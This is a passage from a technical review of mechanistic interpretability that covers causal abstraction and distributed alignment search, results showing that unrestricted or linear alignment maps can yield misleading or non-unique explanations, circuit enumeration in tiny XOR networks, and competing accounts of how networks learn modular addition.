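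A wrong map fails some of the tests. Suppose the map assigns only neuron a to B₁, and the source is (0, 1, 0, 0), where a = 0 and b = 1. Copying a into the base changes nothing, so the network still outputs no, while the algorithm outputs yes.

### Distributed alignment search

Trained networks rarely keep each variable in its own neurons. A network might store a variable as the sum of two neurons that also carry other information. Copying either neuron alone would then transfer only part of the variable, along with some of the other information. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees turns the sum into a single coordinate that can be copied separately. In a network trained on hierarchical equality, Geiger and other researchers found that no set of neurons matched the two-variable algorithm, but a rotation of a hidden layer did.

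Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds the rotation by training it. DAS rotates the activations for the base and the source, copies a few chosen coordinates from source to base, rotates the result back, and runs the rest of the network. It then compares the output with the algorithm's answer and adjusts the rotation to make agreement more likely. The network's weights never change. Researchers then measure accuracy on pairs not used in training.

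DAS trains the map to raise the same score that later serves as evidence, so the meaning of a high score depends on how much freedom the map has.

### Any algorithm fits if the map is free

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, allowed the map to be any reversible function instead of only a rotation. They proved that every algorithm for a task is then a causal abstraction of every network that meets five conditions:

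- The possible inputs are countable, as they are for text and digital images.
- Every layer is injective, meaning that two different inputs never produce the same activations.
- From every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible answer.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to give each of the algorithm's variables a place in the right order, with a neuron to spare in every layer.
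- The network solves the task.

The injectivity condition is mild. Sutter and colleagues proved that a transformer with random weights satisfies it with probability 1, ignoring rounding. The theorem covers interventions that copy values that some input could produce, like the one in the table, but not interventions that set a variable to an arbitrary number.

The proof builds the map one layer at a time. Only countably many activation vectors can occur in a layer, so the map can give each vector new coordinates, any one of which uniquely identifies the whole vector. Because the layer is injective, that coordinate also identifies the input and therefore determines the value of every variable in the algorithm.

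Suppose an intervention copies one coordinate from a source to a base. The result is a mixed list, such as code 7 in the first coordinate and code 12 in all the others. No ordinary input produces this list, so the map can be defined to turn it back into any unused activation vector. The list identifies both the source and the base, which is enough to work out the algorithm's answer, so the vector is chosen to make the network give that answer. Such a vector is always available because small changes to a vector that clearly produces "yes" still produce "yes", which leaves uncountably many candidates, and only countably many are already used.

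The resulting map is a large lookup table that already contains the algorithm's answers. Perfect agreement is therefore no evidence that the network runs the algorithm, because a map built the same way for a different algorithm would agree just as well.

### Tests on random networks

Sutter and colleagues tested whether training can find such maps, which the existence proof leaves open. They used reversible neural networks of various sizes as alignment maps and studied a three-layer network that was over 99% accurate on hierarchical equality. With rotations, agreement with the two-variable algorithm dropped substantially in the third layer, which would normally suggest that the variables are found earlier in the network. But agreement was close to perfect in every layer when the maps were non-linear, so it no longer indicated where the variables were.

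The most complex maps also scored over 80% on an untrained network with random weights, in the best of five runs. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the network solves the task. The maps could score this high because every test case included an intervention, through which the map could supply the answer.

The results were more extreme for indirect object identification (IOI). Sutter and colleagues used models with 31 million to 410 million parameters from Pythia, a family of open language models with copies saved throughout training. Their algorithm had one variable, which recorded whether the names in the sentence came in the order ABAB or ABBA. With a non-linear map, interchange-intervention accuracy was 100% for randomly initialised models of every size, even though the two smallest never learn the task when trained.

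The 410-million-parameter model started to get the task right at around step 3,000 of training. An eight-layer map agreed almost perfectly with the algorithm at every step, including step zero, while one- and two-layer maps reached perfect agreement only later in training. Rotations came close to perfect agreement only once the model was fully trained, and their scores roughly followed the model's own performance. This suggests that training makes the variable easier to extract, which the eight-layer map's score does not show. Sutter and colleagues found the linear reading intuitive but could not justify it formally. Rotations also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they too may have learned part of the task.

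Training failed to find some maps that exist in theory. A third algorithm for hierarchical equality copies the first object into a variable, and its accuracy stayed near 50% with every kind of map. A non-linear map could fit 1,000 training examples of this algorithm with over 99% accuracy, but reached no more than 55% when given 1.28 million.

### What success on new inputs shows

The IOI maps were tested on new sentences, but these contained names the maps had been trained on. When Sutter and colleagues used separate sets of names for training and testing the maps, the non-linear map failed on the random 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, it still worked perfectly, and a rotation did reasonably well.

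The map for the random model seems to have memorised how particular names appeared in its activations, whereas the trained model represents name order in a way that carries over to other names. A researcher who reports only accuracy on familiar names cannot tell these cases apart.

Generalisation is much less useful for choosing between algorithms. Sutter and colleagues showed this with networks whose algorithm they had chosen themselves. The task used three comparisons, P, Q and R, and two formulas that always give the same answer:

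(P and Q) or (Q and R)

Q and (P or R)

They trained one network so that swapping particular neurons in its second layer had the effects that the first formula predicts. Rotations at that layer correctly scored the first formula higher, at about 100% against 75% for the second. With non-linear maps, the gap almost disappeared. When they trained another network on the second formula, rotations again scored the correct formula higher, at about 100% against 65%, but non-linear maps gave both formulas perfect scores. The test inputs were new each time, so the non-linear maps generalised but still failed to identify the algorithm.

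### The rock that implements every computation

Philosophers had a version of this problem decades earlier. As Geiger and colleagues recount, an early view held that a physical system implements a computation if its states can be mapped to the computation's states so that the transitions match. Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) argued that this condition is trivial to satisfy. Suppose a machine goes through the states A, B, A, B in four minutes while a rock warms in the sun. If we label the rock's condition "A" in the first and third minutes and "B" in the second and fourth, then on this view the rock has implemented the machine's computation.

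David Chalmers replied in 1996 that for a physical system to implement a computation, the mapping between them must hold for what would have happened in other circumstances as well as for what did happen. The labels don't determine what the rock would have done if it had started in B. He also required the computation's state to have several components, each corresponding to its own part of the physical system, with the right causal relations between the parts.

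Causal abstraction already includes versions of both requirements. It uses interchange interventions to test counterfactuals, and it requires each variable to have its own coordinates. The theorem shows that this isn't enough if there are no limits on how the map defines the coordinates. Geiger and colleagues therefore call it an even stronger triviality argument.

They still defend causal abstraction as an account of what it means to implement a computation, even with unrestricted maps. They argue that a map that passes the test gives us a way to control the system. Someone with the map can change one variable while leaving the others alone and get the result the algorithm predicts. On their view of causal explanation, implementing an algorithm means nothing more than this.

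Geiger and colleagues give the example of a circuit that computes hierarchical equality with two units. D₁ checks whether the first pair matches, and D₂ computes the final answer directly from all four inputs. No unit checks the second pair. But D₁ and D₂ are equal exactly when the second pair matches, so we can define B₂ as "D₁ equals D₂" and say that the circuit implements the two-variable algorithm. To set B₂ to false, we would have to rewire D₂ so that it always gives the opposite of D₁. Geiger and colleagues acknowledge that many people will feel this circuit doesn't really run the algorithm.

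They answer that the intuition is about good explanation, which requires more than implementation. We usually want an explanation to predict what a system will do on inputs we haven't tried, or after further training. If a child compares pairs of shapes and faces by the two-variable algorithm, we can expect the child to manage pairs of arrows too. A map that has little to do with how the system works gives us no reason to expect this. They cite Huang and colleagues (2025), who used only linear maps and found that locating causal variables in language models helped predict how the models would handle variants of a task.

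Under this defence, a network can implement many algorithms at once, so implementation alone does not identify a unique one. Prediction may do so, depending on the case. The two formulas above make the same predictions for every input, so only interventions inside the network could favour one of them. Geiger and colleagues also stress that the gerrymandered maps are hard to learn, but on hierarchical equality this was true only of the maps for the algorithm that copies the first object.

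### Linear maps can mislead too

Restricting maps to rotations rules out the lookup table. It doesn't remove every ambiguity, as Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed with a network of three hidden neurons. The network outputs its input x:

h = (x, 0, x), output = 0 · h₁ + 2 · h₂ + 1 · h₃

Neuron h₁ carries x but is disconnected from the output. Neuron h₂ is connected but dormant, since it is always 0. Only h₃ both carries x and affects the output. Now run the network on x = 1 and copy in values from a run on x = 5:

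| What is copied | Activations afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The direction (1, 1, 0) | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The intervention along the direction (1, 1, 0) uses only the sum h₁ + h₂, which is 1 in one run and 5 in the other. It adds 2 to both h₁ and h₂ to raise the sum by 4. The difference in the sum comes entirely from h₁, but half of the correction is applied to h₂, which becomes active and changes the output. The direction scores as well as h₃, although neither h₁ nor h₂ passes x to the output in normal operation.

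Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. They used DAS to look for a direction that encodes which name comes first, and searched the layer-8 MLP, which Wang and colleagues had found to contribute little. Patching the direction they found reduced the model's preference for the right name by 47% on average, but patching the entire MLP layer, including that direction, slightly increased the preference. The layer has room for many such directions because its output weights turn 3,072 activations into 768 numbers and so ignore at least 2,304 dimensions.

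One can check whether a direction is illusory by removing its disconnected part and patching what remains. This reduced the effect of the MLP direction from 47% to 14%, but reduced the effect of a direction in the residual stream only from 141% to 128%. An effect above 100% means that the model on average came to prefer the wrong name.

Wu and colleagues (2024) objected to the word "illusion". *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) summarises their argument that a faithful representation may lie partly in dimensions that later layers ignore, so an intervention can use those dimensions and still be faithful. For example, a network might store x in two neurons, as (x, x), while the next layer uses only the second. The direction (1, 1) then fairly describes how the network represents x, even though the first neuron is disconnected.

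The reply is right that a disconnected part is not enough to show that a direction is spurious. However, patching still works in this two-neuron example after the disconnected part is removed, whereas in GPT-2 most of the effect went away. Makelov and colleagues raise a more serious difficulty themselves. In the three-neuron network, (1, 1, 0) can be described as a direction that carries x to the output, while the contributions of the remaining directions cancel. Rotating the hidden layer makes this description look as natural as the original. They argue that the same reading is implausible for a language model, because nearly every MLP layer between two communicating components would have to contain signals that happen to cancel. This is a judgement about plausibility that the patching scores alone cannot settle.

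### Which maps to allow

*Parasite Features* extends the problem to pairs of directions that are both active in normal use. Suppose a layer has one coordinate for the subject's gender and another for its number, and the model uses a plural verb when the number coordinate is above 0. "The man" is (−1, −1) and "the woman" is (1, −1). A rotation has to read and write along the same direction, so patching from "the woman" into "the man" can raise the number coordinate by at most 1, to 0, which is not enough for a plural verb. A general linear map can read gender and write along (1, 1.5), which moves "the man" to (1, 2), so the model continues with "are".

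The intervention makes it look as if the model produces plural verbs for women. Sutter, Yao and colleagues call this a parasite feature. They proved that an invertible linear map can always produce one if one direction in the layer separates the inputs, another steers the output, and the groups of inputs are far enough apart. They proved a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

They then produced the gender effect in Pythia-1B, using a rotation followed by a linear map on two coordinates. Nobody would propose that mechanism, so the result is harmless in itself, but their other case is harder to dismiss. When Llama 3.1 8B adds 27 and 64, a researcher might expect it to use a "carry the one" variable, as an earlier benchmark had proposed. Searching with rotations did not locate the variable. With the slightly more flexible map, copying in "no carry" from 18 + 11 could change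 the answer from 91 to 81.

Further checks suggested that this was a parasite as well. The map had found a two-dimensional plane in which inputs with and without a carry differed along one diagonal, while the model's answer changed along the other. The two directions could be lined up for a genuine feature, whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural. Removing the plane from the model lowered its accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, although self-repair could have hidden some of the damage.

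The definition of causal abstraction does not determine which class of maps to use. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that an abstraction carries over to any reversible relabelling of a network, provided the interventions are relabelled too. The case for linear maps therefore has to come from evidence about how networks store information. Geiger and colleagues knew of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model stores non-linearly, but small recurrent networks do store sequences that way. A rotation would miss such a variable. More flexible maps would catch it, but they would also admit more parasites.

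Proving that only one map works would not remove the risk either. *Parasite Features* points out that an alignment between a network and an algorithm can be perfectly identifiable and still be parasitic.

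## Counting every explanation in very small networks

A language model has too many candidate explanations to check them all, but a computer can check every one for a small enough network. Méloux and colleagues did this with tiny multi-layer perceptrons that they trained on logic gates. Their main example was XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two binary inputs is 1.

### Four searches

Interpretability researchers usually look for a mechanism in one of two ways. Some find a circuit first and then work out what it computes, which Méloux and colleagues call "where-then-what". Others start with an algorithm and look for where the network runs it, which is "what-then-where". Each strategy has two steps at which more than one answer could pass, so Méloux and colleagues ran four searches, one for each step. The counts below are for one network trained on XOR.

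| Search | Pass mark | Number that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits | The circuit alone gives the right output on every input | 85 |
| Readings of a circuit | The true-or-false values assigned to the neurons fit together as logic gates on every input | About 536 per circuit |
| Algorithms | Some placement in the network has perfect interchange-intervention accuracy | 2 |
| Placements of an algorithm | Perfect interchange-intervention accuracy, using no more neurons than necessary | 159 across the two algorithms |

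The first strategy therefore gives more than 45,000 explanations of a network that computes a function with four possible inputs. The second gives far fewer, but they still include two different algorithms.

### One neuron, three gates

Most of those 45,000 explanations come from the second search. Recall the neuron that adds two inputs and counts as OR or AND depending on the threshold for "true". If its weights are slightly unequal, a third reading becomes possible. Suppose it computes 1.1x₁ + 0.9x₂:

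| Input (x₁, x₂) | Activation | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 1 | Threshold 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | false | false | false |
| (0, 1) | 0.9 | true | false | false |
| (1, 0) | 1.1 | true | true | false |
| (1, 1) | 2 | true | true | true |
| Reading | | x₁ OR x₂ | a copy of x₁ | x₁ AND x₂ |

The neuron's neighbours rule out some of these readings. For example, a second neuron could compute 0.9x₁ + 1.1x₂, with the network outputting "true" when the two activations add up to between 1 and 3. The sums for the four inputs are 0, 2, 2 and 4, so the network computes XOR. The second neuron can be read as OR, a copy of x₂, or AND, which together with the first neuron's three readings makes nine combinations.

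Reading both neurons as OR fails. Both would be true on (0, 1) and on (1, 1), but the network's output differs between those inputs, and no logic gate can produce two different outputs from the same values. Three of the nine combinations pass this check: OR with AND, AND with OR, and the two copies. In the first two, the network computes whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are. In the third, it passes the inputs along unchanged and does all the computation in the last step.

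Each additional neuron in the circuit multiplies the number of possible combinations of readings. Three neurons with eight readings each would have 512 combinations before any check, so an average in the hundreds does not require an unusual network.

### Width, tasks and digits

Méloux and colleagues repeated the counts on many trained networks. As the hidden layers widened from 2 neurons to 5, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of networks had exactly one placement, and none had exactly one circuit reading. Training for longer or adding noise did not remove the problem.

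Some of the growth with width is automatic, because wider networks have more candidates. Two neighbouring layers of width 2 have 4 connections between them, and so 16 subsets of connections. At width 5 they have 25 connections and about 34 million subsets. The number of candidates for that one pair of layers grows by a factor of about two million, while the number of readings that pass grows by a factor of about 24,000. The results therefore show that more readings pass as width increases, which is what matters to someone who wants a single answer, but not that a candidate in a wide network is more likely to pass.

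By contrast, the counts fell when the same network was trained on more gates at once, up to four. This may be because a network that learns more gates has fewer spare neurons that could serve as a second route.

*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, a follow-up that also trained small networks on Boolean tasks, likewise found that wider hidden layers significantly increased the number of equivalent circuits. Methods that push a network towards sparsity, such as penalising the total size of its weights, were only weakly correlated with uniqueness, while task complexity was a strong predictor. On simpler tasks, networks collapsed to one causal pathway, but the number of redundant circuits went up. A network can therefore have many circuits but only one causal pathway, if many of the circuits are variants of that pathway.

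The weak result for sparsity is a little surprising, since sparse training can make networks look much more orderly. In *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (2026), a network with three hidden layers of 300 neurons learned five arithmetic tasks, such as a + b and ab, under a sparsity penalty. Silencing its weights one at a time revealed groups that mattered mainly for particular tasks, and the pattern recurred in independently trained networks. But the experiment did not test for rival circuits within a network, so the same network may well have both tidy modules and non-unique circuits.

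Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network on MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. They could not check every circuit in it, so they kept the early layers whole and enumerated only the circuits in the small final part. They found 3,209 that passed. Adding the early layers to any of these gives a circuit for the entire network, so the entire network has at least that many. Multiple circuits are therefore not limited to networks with two binary inputs, but the part they enumerated was still tiny.

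### How many of the explanations are really different?

A total of 85 circuits sounds less impressive if most of them are the same circuit with a harmless connection added. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, give a toy example that is small enough to sort by hand. A network has six components, and its output is the XOR of all six values:

- v₁ = x₂
- v₂ = v₃ = x₁
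- v₄ = v₅ = x₁ XOR x₂
- v₆ = 0

The duplicates cancel, so the network outputs x₂. Leaving a component out has the same effect as setting it to 0.

Of the 64 subsets of components, 16 output x₂ on every input. Eleven of these contain a smaller circuit that also works, which leaves {v₁} and four pairs, each made of v₂ or v₃ together with v₄ or v₅. The four pairs differ only in which copies they use. So the 16 perfect circuits reduce to two distinct ones, one that reads x₂ directly and one that recovers it from x₁ and x₁ XOR x₂.

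Choosing the smallest circuit would leave only {v₁}. However, the full network depends no more on v₁ than on the others, since flipping any one of v₁ through v₅ flips the output. Choosing the smallest circuit here is therefore a convention for breaking the tie.

In practice, researchers may not find the smallest circuit. A common method starts with the whole network and removes one component at a time, keeping each removal that doesn't break the output. In this example, it can remove only v₆, so it stops at five components although one would be enough. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four meanings of "minimal", and this result satisfies the two weaker ones. It fails the stronger requirements that no group of components can be removed and that no smaller circuit exists anywhere in the network.

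Méloux and colleagues' count of 85 circuits would probably shrink in a similar way. The 159 placements are less open to this objection because they are already minimal, although some may still be mirror images of one another. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, by Sun and Toneva, proposes that two interpretations are equivalent if all their possible implementations are equivalent, a principle that could be used to merge duplicates.

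Merging duplicates will not always leave one explanation. *Paper Spotlight* (2025), a blog post about the enumeration study, gives an XOR network with three hidden neurons whose weights are set by hand. The neurons carry h₁ = x₁, h₂ = x₂ and h₃ = x₁ AND x₂, and the output is 1 when h₁ + h₂ − 2h₃ is above ½. The post describes two ways to group the terms:

(h₁ − h₃) + (h₂ − h₃) > ½

(1 − h₃) + (h₁ + h₂ − h₃) > 1½

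In the first line, the brackets mean "x₁ but not x₂" and "x₂ but not x₁", and the output neuron is an OR gate. In the second, they mean "not both" and "at least one", and the output neuron is an AND gate. Adding 1 to both sides of one inequality gives the other. But the two algorithms' intermediate variables are true on different inputs, so renaming them, or swapping true and false, does not turn one algorithm into the other.

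Interventions do not distinguish these two readings either. In both, changing one bracket while holding the other fixed gives the output that the gate predicts, for every combination of values. Requiring each variable to be a single neuron would exclude both readings and leave a plainer description in terms of h₁, h₂ and h₃. That requirement would need a separate justification, and it would also exclude variables that a network actually spreads over several neurons.

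### Only four inputs

The XOR circuits had to be right on only four inputs, which is a weak test. Four binary answers can form 16 patterns, so a circuit that gave random answers would pass one time in 16.

Hadad and colleagues tested how often circuits that match an image classifier on sampled images also match it on nearby ones. They searched for circuits both by checking agreement with the full network on the samples and by using verification software to prove agreement on every image within a small distance of them. Depending on the dataset, only 9.5% to 46.5% of the circuits that passed on samples also matched the network on all the nearby images. The proven circuits were only slightly larger. On MNIST they averaged 15.8 neurons against 12.6, though finding one took about ten minutes instead of a third of a second. Many circuits that pass the usual tests would therefore fail a stricter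 one, but even when a circuit is proven to match the network, other circuits may be proven to match it too.

The blog series "Which Circuit is it?" enumerated the circuits of another small XOR network and found several that were right on all four inputs. It then compared these circuits with the full network on inputs with added noise and on stretched inputs such as (0, 10). *Poking and Editing the Circuits*, the third post, reports that these tests did not distinguish between the best two circuits, numbered 34 and 44.

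That network had been trained with noisy inputs. In a second network, trained with almost no noise, the circuits differed more clearly, but different tests favoured different circuits. Circuit 44 matched the network better than circuit 47 on noisy inputs but worse on stretched ones. Training on four exact points leaves a network's behaviour elsewhere largely unconstrained, so a circuit's agreement with it there may be weak evidence of how the network computes XOR. Testing on a wider range of inputs is still worthwhile because it exposes circuits that were right by luck, but there has to be a reason to care about the new inputs.

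### Deleting the rest of the network

A network may behave differently when most of it is removed, so Hadad and colleagues also checked whether circuits found by setting the other components to zero or to their averages still matched the network for all values those components could take over a range of inputs. Between 33% and 63% did. Some circuits therefore score perfectly only because of the particular values used to replace the other components.

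Deletion cannot explain the whole problem, though. The 159 placements passed interchange interventions, which leave the rest of the network running.

The "Which Circuit is it?" series used interventions to try to break the tie between circuits 34 and 44. Changing neurons that the circuit shares with the full network, within their normal range, slightly favoured circuit 34. Changing neurons outside the circuit had little effect within the normal range. Setting those neurons to extreme values changed the network's output for every candidate, so no candidate's deleted part was irrelevant in all conditions. How much this should count against a circuit is debatable, since values that never occur in use may not matter to an explanation of normal behaviour.

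The fourth post, *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, describes running the network on two different inputs and swapping activations between the runs, treating the circuit as one block and the rest of the network as another. Several circuits scored perfectly on two familiar tests, which measured whether the circuit was enough to restore the right answer and whether disturbing it destroyed that answer. Two tests of the rest of the network distinguished the circuits better. They measured whether the rest could restore the answer without the circuit and whether disturbing the rest would spoil the answer. Circuit 34 alone had the best score on both.

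But "circuit 34" is only a set of neurons. Different sets of connections among those neurons also reproduce the behaviour, and some of these sets are not subsets of one another. All of these variants had identical scores. In this one network, better tests narrowed down where the computation happens to a set of neurons, which would be enough for many purposes, but not to a set of connections.

### A weak standard for an interpretation

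The largest count, the hundreds of readings per circuit, depends on the most lenient criterion. A reading meets this criterion if its gates are consistent on inputs that actually occur, even if it does not predict what happens when someone changes a neuron.

The two-neuron example above shows how much difference this makes. If we give the first neuron its value from the input (0, 1) and the second its value from (1, 0), both activations are 0.9. Under the reading in which the neurons are copies of x₁ and x₂, both count as false, so the reading predicts an output of false. But the activations add up to 1.8, and the network outputs true.

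The other two readings also fail. If the first neuron, read as OR, takes its value from (0, 0) and the second, read as AND, takes its value from (0, 1), both gates are false, but the sum is 1.1 and the output is true. The reading with the gates swapped fails in the same way. An interchange test therefore rules out all three surviving readings. This suggests that true-or-false values are the wrong way to describe these neurons, since the output depends on a sum.

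So a good part of the median of 910,000 readings at width 5 may be an artefact of a standard that few researchers would defend once they saw it applied. The count of placements is better evidence because it uses the stricter criterion. At that width it is about 250 times smaller, but still in the thousands.

### From toy networks to language models

A single network with two incompatible explanations that both meet the criteria refutes the claim that the criteria guarantee a unique explanation. This holds whether the total is 85 or 2. The network's small size is a strength, because nobody can object that the search missed something.

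The counts are much less useful for estimating how often the problem arises in large models. In these experiments, wider networks tended to have more explanations, and networks that learned more tasks at once tended to have fewer. Language models are far wider than these networks and also learn far more tasks. No one has measured which effect is stronger in large models, and a trend from widths 2 to 5 can't safely be extrapolated to them. *Paper Spotlight* and the "Which Circuit is it?" posts each analyse networks chosen to display the problem, so their results don't measure how common it is.

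Researchers have other ways to look for rival explanations in language models, and *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) argues that these models should in general contain circuits with little overlap. Exhaustive counting is also possible within a small group of components. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* tested all 4,096 subsets of 12 selected neurons in three models of between one and two billion parameters. The models answered two-step questions, such as one whose answer is "Scar" and whose intermediate step is "Simba". Copying in the 12 neurons' values from a question about the first step usually made the model prefer the intermediate answer. In 17 of the 28 cases where this worked, two subsets with no neuron in common could each do it alone. This happened in 3 of 10 cases in one model, 7 of 10 in another and 7 of 8 in the third. These subsets are sufficient to change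 an answer, which is weaker than being sufficient to produce one, and the experiment could not detect rivals among the thousands of neurons outside the chosen 12.

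## Training the same task again: do networks learn the same algorithm?

Researchers can also look for non-uniqueness by training many networks on one task and comparing what they learn. The usual task is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around at a fixed modulus. On a clock, the modulus is 12, so 10 + 3 = 1. The network receives two numbers, a and b, and scores every possible answer c.

### Adding by rotating

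Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) found in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* that small transformers trained on this task turn addition into rotation around a circle. With a modulus of 12, each step is 30°, so 10 sits at 300° and 3 at 90°. The angles add up to 390°, which is the same as 30°, the position of 1.

The network stores each number as a pair of coordinates, the cosine and sine of its angle, so it needs a trigonometric identity to add two angles A and B:

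cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

A similar identity gives the sine. The network then scores each candidate c by the cosine of the angle between c and the sum. The right answer scores 1, but its neighbours score almost as high, at cos 30° = 0.87. Trained networks widen this gap by using several circles with different step sizes. On a second circle with steps of 150°, the neighbours score −0.87. Added over the two circles, the right answer scores 2 and no wrong answer scores more than 1.

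### The Clock and the Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, called this algorithm the Clock and described a second one, the Pizza. The Clock has to multiply a coordinate of *a* by a coordinate of *b*, which an attention layer can do. Zhong and colleagues trained one transformer with ordinary attention and another with attention fixed at a constant, both with a modulus of 59. They concluded that the first used the Clock and the second the Pizza.

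The Pizza starts with the same circle but takes the average of the two points. If several pairs have the same sum, their averages all lie on one line through the centre. Here are three pairs that sum to 1 with a modulus of 12:

| Pair | Angles | Direction of the average | Distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0°, 30° | 15° | 0.97 |
| 5 and 8 | 150°, 240° | 195° | 0.71 |
| 10 and 3 | 300°, 90° | 15° | 0.26 |

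The network now has to recognise the line, whichever side of the centre the average falls on. Absolute values are enough for this, because |cos t| − |sin t| is approximately cos 2t. Doubling 15° or 195° gives 30°, the position of 1. ReLU neurons can compute absolute values in pairs, since |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z), so the Pizza doesn't need attention to multiply.

If w is the angle of one step, the two algorithms give c these scores:

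Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor in the Pizza is the average's distance from the centre, which is zero when the two numbers are directly opposite each other on the circle. With a modulus of 12, 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 both average to the centre, so a single Pizza gives them the same output even though the answers are 8 and 10.

Zhong and colleagues used two measurements to tell the algorithms apart. Distance irrelevance runs from 0 to 1 and is low if the right answer's score depends on the difference between a and b, as it should in the Pizza algorithm. It was 0.17 for the constant-attention model and 0.85 for the other. Gradient symmetricity measures how similarly small changes to a and b affect the scores. The effects should be the same if the network averages the two inputs, but generally not if it multiplies them. Gradient symmetricity was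 99% for the constant-attention model and 33% for the other.

They also isolated single circles in the constant-attention model and found that the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in its scores, against 75% for the Clock formula. A researcher who fitted only the Clock formula could easily have mistaken the Pizza for a Clock. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, generated artificial scores from each formula and found that the other formula explained 81% of their variance.

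To find out what determines which algorithm a network learns, Zhong and colleagues blended constant and ordinary attention in different proportions. As the share of ordinary attention rose, the learned algorithm changed fairly sharply from the Pizza to the Clock, and wider networks needed a larger share before this happened. They suggest that extra width strengthens the linear layers more than it strengthens attention.

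One network can also run several copies of an algorithm. The constant-attention model ran a copy of the Pizza on each of three main circles. Its accuracy was 33% with only one of these circles and 91% with all three. It also had three weaker circles, on which pairs that were nearly opposite on a main circle were close together, and with all six circles its accuracy was 100%. Some networks may be hybrids, with a Clock on some circles and a Pizza on others.

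These two algorithms may not be typical. In the study, only 34% of the one-layer transformers and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers arranged numbers in circles. The others used lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left the algorithms those networks use for future work.

### Is there one abstract algorithm?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one strategy. It resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which splits a problem with a large modulus into problems with smaller ones. For example, the answer to 10 + 3 with a modulus of 12 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3, so it is 1, 4, 7 or 10. It also leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, so it is 1, 5 or 9, and the answer must be 1 because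 no other number is on both lists.

A prime modulus such as 59 has no smaller factors, so exact lists of this kind aren't available. McCracken and colleagues propose that each neuron responds to an approximate list of answers that lie close together on that neuron's circle. Several circles with different step sizes then narrow the answer down to one. They proved that a number of randomly chosen circles proportional to the logarithm of the modulus is enough to separate the right answer clearly from the others. The number of circles in trained networks also grew logarithmically with the modulus, both in transformers and in multi-layer perceptrons with trainable embeddings. When the modulus was 66, which has smaller factors, networks tended to use the step sizes that give exact lists.

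This claim is compatible with differences between the Clock and the Pizza. McCracken and colleagues compare their abstract algorithm to breadth-first search, a graph-exploration method that programmers can implement with a queue or a linked list. They write that the same features can come from "very different pizza or clock circuits".

In a later paper, *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), largely the same team, go further and argue that the Clock does not occur naturally. They downloaded Zhong and colleagues' models and looked at all the neurons that share a circle as a group. In the supposed Clock, the inputs to these neurons formed a disc, just as they did in the Pizza. Averaging produces a disc, whereas the Clock should produce a ring.

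Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues then trained 703 networks of each of four designs and recorded which inputs activated each neuron most strongly. On a statistical measure of distance, the constant-attention and ordinary-attention networks were 0.03 apart, while the two most different designs were 0.29 apart. But the two attention designs differed a good deal in gradient symmetricity, where the distance between them was 0.78 and the largest between any two designs was 1.35. The researchers describe the attention designs as very close under all metrics, which is hard to reconcile with the 0.78. They also report that a few neurons in the ordinary-attention networks have a term that depends on the sum a + b, as in the Clock. The disc is good evidence that the Clock is not a complete account of those networks, but it does not show that the two designs compute everything in the same way.

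Work from 2026 has not settled the matter. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) cites the Clock and the Pizza as separate algorithms and also cites the proposed unification, while *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) still describes the standard small transformer as using the Clock. Sager and colleagues trained networks with more than ten learning rules, and every rule that led to generalisation produced the same periodic computation, with a distance irrelevance above 0.97. They conclude that none of these networks used the Pizza. This is weak evidence about transformers, because the networks were fully connected and received a and b side by side. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues had already found that design to be far from the Pizza on the same measure.

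Sager and colleagues' experiment is more informative about where an algorithm runs. Their networks shared an algorithm but distributed it differently across neurons. With standard training, the computation was concentrated in the equivalent of about 154 of a layer's 256 neurons. When the researchers rescaled the learning signal to be equally strong for every neuron, the computation spread over the equivalent of about 254.

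### Two readings of group multiplication

Modular addition is a group operation, and so is combining shuffles of five cards. There are 120 possible shuffles, and multiplying two of them means doing one and then the other. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (*A Toy Model of Universality*, 2023) and Stander, Yu and colleagues (*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, 2023) both trained networks of the same design, with one hidden layer, on this task but reached different conclusions.

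Chughtai and colleagues concluded that the networks use group representations. A representation assigns a matrix to each shuffle so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the shuffles. On this reading, the network looks up the matrices for a and b and multiplies them to get the matrix for ab. For each candidate c, it then multiplies this matrix by the matrix for the inverse of c and uses the trace of the product, the sum of its diagonal entries, as c's score. The trace is largest when c = ab. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is twice the Clock's score.

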